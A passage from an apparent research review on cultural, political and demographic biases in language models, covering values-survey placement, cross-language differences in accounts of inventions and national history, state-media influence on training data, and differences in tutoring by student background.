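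Once the prompt named the country, the average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. Of the four models, all but Gemini still placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that older models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of almost every scale. The newer models improve on this and mostly distinguish between countries.

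The models' picture of each country is somewhat out of date. On average, the survey round that best matched a model's answers was 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest round. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five societies the models placed least accurately. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced 45% to 68% of the movement. A sociology student who asks a model how attitudes in Turkey have changed might therefore get the right direction but too small a change.

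### How much of a position is noise

A model's position on the map can shift when the wording changes, so it is less precise than it looks. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad measured this shift in twelve models, which they compared with 88 countries. They asked the ten questions in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), with ten descriptions of the respondent in each. They also repeated one fixed wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

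The table gives each model's average position in the neutral tone. A higher first number means stronger self-expression values, and a higher second number means stronger secular-rational values. The last column gives the number of questions on which the noise, measured as explained below, was larger than the differences between models.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with more noise than signal |
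|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
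| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

All ten models placed on the map are in its self-expression half, including the four from Chinese developers. On the other axis, they range from clearly traditional to extremely secular, and two of the Qwen models are so secular that they fall outside the published chart. One likely reason for such extreme positions is that a country's position averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree, while a model may give the same extreme answer every time.

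Llama and AceGPT have no position because they refused some questions. Llama refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model with further training on Arabic text, refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best separate one country from another, so the more carefully a developer trains a model to stay out of such disputes, the less researchers can learn about it with this method. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the answers noisier, as happened when Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is.

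Changing only the tone in the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to the gaps between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. An operator might well use the system prompt to ask for a "warm, encouraging" tutor without expecting this to affect answers about religion or abortion. On average, the friendly and combative tones both pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so a different tone would not generally have cancelled their existing lean.

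To judge whether an answer says anything distinctive about a model, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model *m* and question *q*:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and the second measures how much they vary across the 30 wordings. σ_culture measures how much the average answers vary between models. A value above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

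When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, repeating the prompt never changed its answer, so σ_seed is 0 (the researchers ran it at fixed settings, so ordinary use may be noisier). Across the 30 wordings, σ_prompt was 1.23. The ratio is therefore 1.23 divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If that standard deviation were 2 points, the ratio would be about 0.6. If it were 1 point, the ratio would be 1.23 and fail the test. Claude's answer differed from its first one in 25 of the 29 other wordings, but a σ_prompt of 1.23 suggests that many of the changes were small.

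The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model–question pairs with enough answers, or 42%, and above 2 for 14 of them. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o failed on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two. The formula is deliberately strict because it adds two standard deviations together, which gives a larger total than the usual way of combining independent errors (1 and 1 make 2 instead of about 1.4). A few of the 49 might pass under the usual method.

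These failures are easy to misread because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, which doesn't show how far the models are from people. If every model answered about 9 on a question where people average 5, the spread would be tiny and the ratio very high, even though the models obviously shared a lean. The 49 failures are therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking that puts one chatbot closer to Finland than another, but they are much weaker evidence against the finding that the models lean towards self-expression.

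The cause of the slant is less certain. Tao and colleagues suggested that it could be the training data, the developers' values or the use of English questions. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains everything, since neither having a Chinese developer nor training on extra Arabic text moved a model's answers to the expected position. But they also asked only in English, and nine of their twelve models are small and unlikely to be used by many students.

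### When the format changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether models have stable values to measure. They tested five leading models of the time on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. In some versions they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for the option's number instead of its text. These formatting changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

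Less direct questions did not produce steadier answers. Khan and colleagues had a model rewrite job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, then asked the five models which version they preferred. Preferences shifted when a model had to explain its reasoning first, and when the prompt cast it as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The researchers also could not safely infer a model's overall profile from one or two cultural dimensions, although the same was true of real countries.

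In their most telling test, Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model produced a ranking when it was forced to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it picked that option every time. They still say that their work does not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results.

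Other researchers disagree about which way forced choices distort the results, and *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute. One team found that models' choices become almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural differences are stronger when models answer in free text, and a third found that the format matters fairly little.

Direct questions may hide part of a model's cultural lean. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found that one small model refused up to 30% of the survey questions and that 40% of another's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. They then turned the questions into dilemmas and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. A question about how important religion is, for example, became one about whether a company should replace religious holidays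 with elective ones. All three models came out more secular and more self-expressive than on the direct questions. To check the dilemmas, they gave both versions to 65 Vietnamese people, whose survey answers matched their dilemma choices on six of the ten topics. On the other four, the dilemmas may not have measured the same values.

The lean towards self-expression has appeared in models from several countries, and with single answers, estimated percentages and dilemmas, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. The size of the lean and the exact position of any one model are less certain.

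### Advice about family and career

Students also ask models for advice, and a model's values may have more effect there than on a questionnaire. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026), Jeripity Venkata gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and went into debt for, and wants to do something else. Others concern an arranged marriage, a husband who expects his wife to give up work, and a manager who is making a mistake. The prompts came from imagined users in ten countries, with and without a sentence naming the country, and produced 840 responses.

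Two other LLMs rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark based on that country's answers to a related World Values Survey question. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was widest on women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8). In advice about the manager, the models were more deferential than the benchmark (−0.26).

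Averaging the published scores over the ten dilemmas shows where the national gaps come from.

| Country | Survey benchmark | Models' advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.82 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.43 |

Of the ten countries, Nigeria has the largest gap between the models' advice and the benchmark, and Japan is the only one where the advice was more group-oriented than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an old stereotype in the training data, which fits Daryani and colleagues' finding that models place Japan poorly. But the models gave Nigerians and Japanese much the same advice, so the two results differ mainly because of the benchmark, which there are reasons to be wary of.

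Some benchmark scores are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which a national average could reach on a survey only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. The rescaling probably stretched each question so that the highest or lowest country was at the end of the scale. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so the models could not have scored as more individualist than Japan on those. Nigeria's is at or near 1 on four, where almost any advice would look too individualist. The general direction of the lean may well be right, but the sizes of the national gaps depend heavily on this choice of scale.

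Some of the pairings between dilemmas and benchmarks are also doubtful. One dilemma describes a person who has had severe anxiety for a year and whose family objects to therapy. Its benchmark is how important religion is in the person's country, but many religious people would tell this person to see the therapist. The LLM judges agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and their instructions named the user's country, which could have influenced their ratings. No people from the ten countries rated the advice.

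The ratings themselves are more informative than the gaps. The advice averaged well above the midpoint for every country except India, where it was about balanced. Americans and Germans also received more individualist advice than their benchmarks, so the advice doesn't simply suit Western users. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between culturally different solutions to a problem. They mostly justified their choices by group solidarity, long-term thinking and performance, and seldom by assertiveness or gender equality. A chatbot might advise a student to leave the degree but justify this by the long-term benefit to the family, and such advice is hard to rate with one number between 1 and 5.

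### From survey answers to what a student reads

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar concern in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 of them about education, and wrote possible responses that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or self-direction. Ten models and 47 American participants picked responses and filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between the values in their questionnaire answers and those in their choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

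Stated values are a poor guide to choices in people as well as in models. But researchers usually have other evidence about people, while some audits of models rely only on a questionnaire. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that the values measured in models by questionnaire often differ from those found in open-ended conversation.

Different analyses can reach opposite conclusions about models' values. On Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, the models ranked self-direction and concern for others near the top and power near the bottom. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which uses the same theory of values, sorts survey respondents around the world into five types. It finds that current models most resemble the smallest type, a group with extreme scores for power. Given this conflict, it would be rash to tell a student that a chatbot has either set of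 values.

All these tests also differ from ordinary study. A survey answer is a number, and even a dilemma usually ends in a choice between fixed options, whereas explaining the Ottoman Empire involves deciding what to mention, whom to quote and how much space to give each side. A model's position near Finland or Jordan on the map does not establish how fairly it would explain Islamic inheritance law to a student in Jordan. A number also cannot show whether a model presents one perspective as neutral, which is an important part of the worry about learners' autonomy.

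### One country, many values

A national average can describe most of a country's people poorly. When Huang and colleagues compared American participants in pairs, the correlations between their value profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs had nearly opposite priorities. The profiles of any two of the ten American and Chinese models correlated at 0.99 or more. Part of this contrast arises because each person answered about a hundred questions while most of the models answered 15,000, and a larger number of answers evens out chance differences. Even so, students who consult several chatbots about a career may hear less disagreement than they would from several classmates.

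The five types of respondents in *Do LLMs Have Values?* also span countries. The largest type, people who value independence and new experiences, makes up 37% of respondents worldwide. The map's coordinates for Jordan or Nigeria don't show these people, or the differences between young and old people or between cities and villages.

Models may also represent some groups within a country better than others. *Implicit bias in digital health* finds that they reproduce health attitudes more accurately for internet users and for people with more education and higher incomes. If the same holds for other attitudes, a model that seems to represent Nigerians well may mainly represent those who use the internet.

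Moving a chatbot closer to the national average would therefore help some students and not others. GPT-4o's default answers might suit a Jordanian student with unusually liberal views better than answers adjusted for Jordan. A conservative student in Helsinki could have as much reason as anyone in Amman to find the default answers foreign, even though GPT-4o and Finland are very close together on the map.

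## What models know and say in different languages

Students mostly ask chatbots about the subjects they are studying, so a model's explanations of early radio or the Ottoman Empire probably affect them more than its answers to a values survey. Those explanations also vary with the language of the question, and sometimes with the country where the model was built. These two influences are hard to separate because a developer's country affects which languages and sources go into the training data.

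### Twenty-one disputed inventions

The radio question comes from a larger audit by Guey and colleagues of 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something, including the telephone, the aeroplane, insulin and calculus. For each dispute they wrote an open question ("Who invented the telephone?") and questions that named two claimants ("Was the telephone invented by Bell or by Meucci?"), with the names in both orders. They translated the questions into twelve languages, nine of them European. In June 2026 they sent the 1,380 prompts to eleven models, five from the United States, five from China and one from Europe, and obtained 75,896 usable answers.

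An LLM then read each answer and recorded which claimants the answer named and whether it treated the credit as disputed. A second LLM from a different developer recoded most of the answers, and the two agreed on 98.4% of the decisions about names. No human coders have checked either LLM's coding, but names are fairly easy to spot.

Guey and colleagues linked each claimant to the main language of the country that champions the claim, which is not always the claimant's own. They linked Nikola Tesla to English, for example, because the United States is the main champion of his claim. They then compared how often answers in that language and in the other languages named the claimant.

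| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Linked language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
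| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |
| Thomas Edison | Light bulb | English | 84% | 84% |

Popov's gain of 37 percentage points is the largest in the audit, about twice the next largest. Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers can hardly gain anything in English because nearly every answer already names them. Edison and Tesla do have room to gain, since a fair number of answers in every language, including English, omit them. Paulescu, whom Romania commemorates as a discoverer of insulin, appears no more often in Romanian than in other languages. Similarly, answers about the disputed discovery of oxygen name Sweden's Carl Wilhelm Scheele no more often in Swedish.

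Magnetic resonance imaging served as a negative control, a case in which the effect should be absent. Its three main claimants are all linked to English, so there are no rival national versions that could vary with the language of the question. English questions still raised their rates by 2 to 4 points. This is far below Popov's gain of 37 points but not far below Meucci's 6, so the smaller gains in the audit are somewhat suspect.

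The models' answers rarely omitted a dispute altogether. Of the answers, 60.5% presented the credit as open, 34.9% gave a main claimant but mentioned a rival or some disagreement, and only 4.6% gave one name as settled fact. That last share was 0.8% for radio and 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting often appears alone. It was 11.2% for open questions and 3.1% for those that named two claimants. A student who doesn't know about the dispute will ask the open question, so the 11.2% figure is more relevant to most learners.

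### Turning the odds ratio into probabilities

Guey and colleagues estimated the effect across all the disputes using logistic regression, which models how several factors change the odds that an answer includes a name. They accounted for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence, and official commemorations such as stamps and holidays. Asking in the claimant's linked language multiplied the odds by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43).

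Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If half of all answers name a claimant, the odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1. Multiplying these odds by 1.80 gives 1.80, which is a probability of 1.80/2.80, or 64%. The same ratio changes other starting probabilities by different amounts.

| Named in other languages | Odds | Odds × 1.80 | Named in the linked language |
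|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.80 | 64% |
| 90% | 9 | 16.2 | 94% |
| 99% | 99 | 178.2 | 99.4% |

The odds ratio of 1.80 corresponds to an average increase of 6.3 percentage points across the whole audit, not to a name being 80% more likely to appear. Popov, the audit's best-known example, is not typical, since his odds rose from about 0.9 to 5.7, a ratio of roughly 6. For open questions alone the ratio was 3.01, which would raise a claimant's chance of being named from 50% to 75%. The effect is moderate on average and larger for open questions, the kind a student is likely to ask.

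### Whether models know local history

A model might leave out Popov because it has not learned about him, or because it has learned about him but produces another name more readily. When the question named a claimant, 84–91% of answers did too. But a model can repeat a name from the question without knowing much about the person, so school examinations are a better test of what it knows.

In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Each exam has short questions on maps, photographs and documents, and an essay of at least 600 words. All the prompts were in Polish, and a trained examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average Polish candidate scored 44.1%.

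On the short questions, almost all the models did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two models and between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. Models had particular trouble with the communist period and with putting events or documents in order. In one case they recognised several sources correctly but could not work out which was the oldest. The papers and official answers are online and may have been in the training data, so the scores could be somewhat inflated. However, the hardest questions were on local history, where memorised answers should have helped.

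GPT-5.4 failed to argue against the proposition in two-thirds of the essays where a good answer should have done so. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the right side. A student could copy the structure of an essay that took the wrong side and never learn that the proposition could be challenged.

Poland has a large written culture and a lot of text online, so its exam is a fairly easy test of regional knowledge. Myung and colleagues' *BLEnD* (2024) tested models on everyday life, such as food and holidays, in 16 countries and regions. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored up to 57 percentage points lower for some cultures than for others. Models did better in the local language when it had plenty of written text, but did better in English when the local language had little. Current models are much stronger,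 so these scores are out of date, but the difference between languages matters for anyone who advises students to ask in their own language.

Tests of general knowledge can also make models' regional knowledge look better than it is. *Global-MMLU* (2024), which translates a widely used American test into 42 languages, found that nearly 85% of the original questions that required geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. A model can score well on such questions in Swahili and still know little about Kenya. INCLUDE, another test from 2024, avoids this problem by taking its questions from local exams in 44 languages.

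### Disputes between nations

Disputes over who invented something are low-stakes. Few people feel threatened by hearing that someone other than Alexander Graham Bell may have invented the telephone, but the population of Transylvania in 1918 still matters to Romanians and Hungarians.

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models answered yes or no, then rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then wrote an essay. In every language they nearly always agreed that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Their answers varied more on statements where national histories conflict. On whether Transylvania was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918, the Hungarian answers scored only 0.38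 for agreement with the overall consensus, where 1 is complete agreement. The Hungarian census of 1910 put Romanian speakers at a little over half of the population, so the answer depends partly on what "predominantly" means. Russian answers scored even lower, at 0.15, on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

Some of the variation between languages is random. When Cocu and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no question four times in the same language, the models gave four identical answers only 75% of the time in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. The models also often gave ratings that contradicted the yes or no they had just given. But random variation is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one on Ceaușescu.

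In East Asia, models' answers sometimes depended more on the developer's country than on the language of the question. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested small models built for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, along with GPT-4. They first asked 70 factual questions, such as "What is your country's name?", and the answers depended mostly on the language. When asked in Korean, Llama 3 gave answers that fitted South Korea 43% of the time and the United States 16%. This is reasonable, since a chatbot has no country and the language is a clue to which one the user means.

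Kim and Kim then asked about four disputes, including the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Of the Korean model's 48 answers on disputes involving Korea, 31 favoured Korea, 6 favoured the other side and 11 gave no clear view. The language of the question made no visible difference, with 7 of 12 answers favouring Korea in Korean, 8 in Chinese, 7 in Japanese and 9 in English.

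The Chinese model was less consistent. On the dispute over the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, it favoured China in six of eight answers in Chinese and Korean, but in only one of eight in Japanese and English. The Japanese model did not clearly lean towards Japan. These results show that a developer's country can outweigh the language of the question, but they cover only four disputes and models that are now old, so they can't show how often it does.

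An answer can also mislead without taking a country's side. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a distorted one promoted by a government or movement. Five medium-sized models wrote about the events in eleven formats, from textbook passages to museum labels. Under neutral instructions, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of responses were no closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. At most 4.2% of the responses that failed this test endorsed the distorted version outright. Far more often, they softened or omitted the worst facts, or treated both versions as equally sound.

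Accuracy varied by format, which is useful for schools to know. Textbook passages and fact checks were among the most accurate, and social media posts, museum labels and debate arguments were among the least. When prompted for the distorted account, the models gave it 81–97% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because LLMs judged the responses and no professional historians helped write the reference accounts. The audit did not vary the language of the question, but its results suggest that checking for false statements would miss most of the problem.

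### Models and their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of languages and developers in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They first asked only for a description, then had the same model rate, in a new conversation, how positively that description portrayed the person. Asking for a description is closer to what a student might do than asking a survey question, but each rating reflects the model's own judgement as well as the text.

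Both the language and the model's origin affected how positively models described people. In Russian, models were more positive about people associated with support for Russia or the Soviet Union, and in English, French and Spanish they were more positive about advocates of minority rights and equality. Models from Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia and the West also differed from one another. The contrast was sharpest between American models writing in English, which were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and Chinese models writing in Chinese, which were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

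Models from the same country also differ. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards international views, and Baidu's model leaned more towards China's own. A company's intended market may matter as much as where it is based.

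| Audit | Effect of the question's language | Effect of the developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | Local claimants usually appear more often | Not tested for national claimants |
| Cocu and colleagues | Large on a few national disputes, small on others | Not tested |
| Kim and Kim | Strong on plain facts, mixed on disputes | Strong for the Korean model, weak or absent for the others |
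| Ortu and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested separately from other differences between models |
| Buyl and colleagues | Clear | Clear, but hard to separate from language |

Across the audits, models are most consistent on well-documented matters and vary more where national accounts conflict. Developers' influence appears mainly in models' judgements about states and political figures. It could come from the choice of training text and raters, or from legal requirements. Chinese regulations, for example, require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

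### How a language selects content

A model learns which words tend to follow which, so a question in Russian tends to bring up names that are common in Russian text. Some knowledge carries over between languages, which is why Newton appears in every language, but the transfer is incomplete. "Попов" and "Popov" are the same name but different tokens. Even if a model has often seen "Попов" beside "радио", the Russian word for radio, it may only weakly link "Popov" with "radio".

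The effect of state media on a model's answers also transfers only partly between languages. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a downloadable model that had seen little Chinese, on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. The model's answers shifted in the government's favour most strongly in Chinese, less in Japanese, and less still in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese than Japanese does. Its answers in English also shifted somewhat.

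Shared letters can't fully explain the home-language advantage. Guey and colleagues found that it persisted, with an odds ratio of 1.49, among claimants linked to languages in the Latin alphabet, whose names look the same everywhere. The amount written about a person doesn't fully explain it either. When they accounted for the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, the odds ratio in that analysis fell only from 1.59 to 1.50. Wikipedia is a crude measure of how much is written about someone in each language, because its editions often translate one another, and local news and school websites probably differ more. How often Popov appears in Russian text about radio may matter more than how much Russian text there is about him.

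A model needs enough text in a language to learn the accounts its speakers give. There is enough Russian text for a model to learn a Russian account of the history of radio, but many smaller languages have too little online text for it to learn much of a local account. A student who asks in one of them may in effect get a translation of text written in a larger language.

Governments can influence what text is available for training models. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched text from state-scripted articles or an official news app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was almost 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from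 known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed the phrases between 3% and almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

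Their Llama experiment then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. It compared scripted news with other state-controlled news on the same subjects and with ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text made its answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country, while the one trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocratic state.

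Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language to hide which answer came from the Chinese prompt. They judged that answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but close to 50% of the time for questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. When a country had less press freedom, answers in its language tended to be more favourable to its government, relative to answers in English. They later replicated the commercial-model results on the newest commercial models.

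The 37-country comparison shows only a correlation, which could also arise if ordinary people write more patriotically in some countries than in others. The Llama experiment can rule out that explanation for its own results, but not for commercial models. Together, the studies make a good case that state media already affect what chatbots say, but they don't establish how much of the difference between languages is due to state media.

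Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested seven small models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They described invented incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before this training and favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, although only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. France's Mistral favoured France only when asked in French, and that result is shaky because in English the model put little probability on either permitted answer.

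The two studies are compatible. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the later training the same, while Bladon and Bent kept the pretraining the same and examined what later training changed. Each study can show that the stage it examined matters, but can't rule out an effect from the other. Bladon and Bent also accept that their pretrained models may have had preferences that a forced choice did not reveal. Their title is therefore too strong. A developer who wanted to reduce a national slant would have to examine both stages.

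### Local history in the local language

The value of the local version to a learner depends on what else the answer includes. When the question is about an invention, asking in the local language mostly adds names to the answer. A Russian pupil who asks about radio in Russian will very probably read about Popov, and almost certainly about Marconi too, since 98% of answers in languages other than Italian name him. A pupil who asks in English gets Marconi and may or may not hear of Popov. Guey and colleagues worry about this pattern but concede that the Russian pupil may be well served. The English speaker gets the narrower account, and nothing on the screen shows that another language would have given a fuller one.

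On political topics, a model can give the local account and omit the others. If a country's press has printed only one account of a massacre for fifty years, an answer built largely from text in that country's language may leave out what a pupil most needs to know. The pupil might learn more by asking in English, if they read it well and have some reason to think of trying.

Language is also a poor guide to who is asking. About a million Hungarian speakers live in Romania, and a pupil among them who asks about 1918 in Hungarian may get an answer that conflicts with the one expected in a Romanian exam. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that when short questions in English and Chinese didn't mention a country, the language affected which country's institutions the models assumed. A Chinese student in Toronto who asks in Chinese about tenants' rights could receive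 a clear and accurate explanation of the wrong country's law. Asking which country the student is in would prevent this, but it would not help the pupil in Romania, whose location doesn't settle which account of 1918 is right.

For disputed history, students would benefit more from being able to get the other side's account in their own language. Current models seem to have enough information to provide it, at least for countries with plenty of text online, but students have to think to ask. The models Guey and colleagues tested were more than three times as likely to leave out every rival when the question didn't name one, so the students who know least about a dispute are also the least likely to learn that it exists.

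## Teaching materials and study advice that change with the learner's background

A model's answer can depend on who seems to be asking as well as on the language of the question. A student may mention being Nigerian, a school may store a disability label in its tutoring software, or an essay may show that English is the writer's second language. A good tutor would adapt to some of this information. But a model may also give different help to two students who need the same help, and neither student sees what the other received.

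### One request, two learners

Researchers test for this with paired prompts, which make the same request but differ in one detail about the learner. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. They added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is White" or "The student is Black / African American."

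Feedback on essays by real Black and White pupils would be harder to compare, because the essays would differ too. In a paired test, each essay serves as its own comparison. If Y is something measurable about the feedback, such as the number of critical comments, the effect of the label over n essays is:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(label A) − Yᵢ(label B)]

Essay *i*'s effect on the feedback is in both terms, so it cancels out. Researchers still need many pairs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and this random variation does not cancel within a single pair.

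The design isolates the cue, but a cue can have several meanings. The name Lakisha, for example, may suggest a family's income as well as its race. Differences in the advice can also be fair, since a pupil who is new to English may want more help with grammar.

### Simpler explanations for some students

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They described the student with one of 27 labels, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled". In one test, the model had to choose the explanation that best suited the student from several ready-made ones at different levels. In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers used three readability formulas to estimate the text's US grade level.

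To score bias, they took the average level for each label, subtracted the average for its group of labels (income, for example) and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose low-, middle- and high-income students got explanations at grades 9, 10 and 11, with a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures). The scores would be −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The "mean absolute bias" is their average distance from zero, 0.33, and the "maximum difference bias" is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, 1.0. These scores make different tests comparable but don't show how many grades apart the groups are. A one-grade gap with a standard deviation of 1 would have the same maximum difference bias as the two-grade gap in this example.

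Mean bias was highest for income, and the maximum difference was high for both income and disability. Both measures were lowest for gender and race. The direction of the bias was less consistent, since GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students than for others but wrote easier ones for them. The writing test is probably more trustworthy, because the reading level rose as it should, from about grade 7 for a child to grade 20 for an expert, while in the choosing test "expert" students often got easier texts than expected.

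The content changed as well. GPT-4o used an example of trading apples for oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, and assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. Models often answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish, even though the prompt was in English.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) report the gaps in grades. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS 20B with Indian and American student profiles that combined several details, and the gaps ran in similar directions when they varied one detail at a time. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The last column converts the published effect sizes into the chance that a randomly chosen explanation for the first group is more complex than one for the second, assuming scores follow a bell curve.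 With no effect, that chance would be 50%.

| Groups compared | Average grade levels | Gap | Chance the first is more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, India | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 | 56% |
| High and low income, United States | 11.23 and 10.62 | 0.61 | 58% |
| Non-disabled and disabled, United States | 11.33 and 10.57 | 0.76 | 61% |

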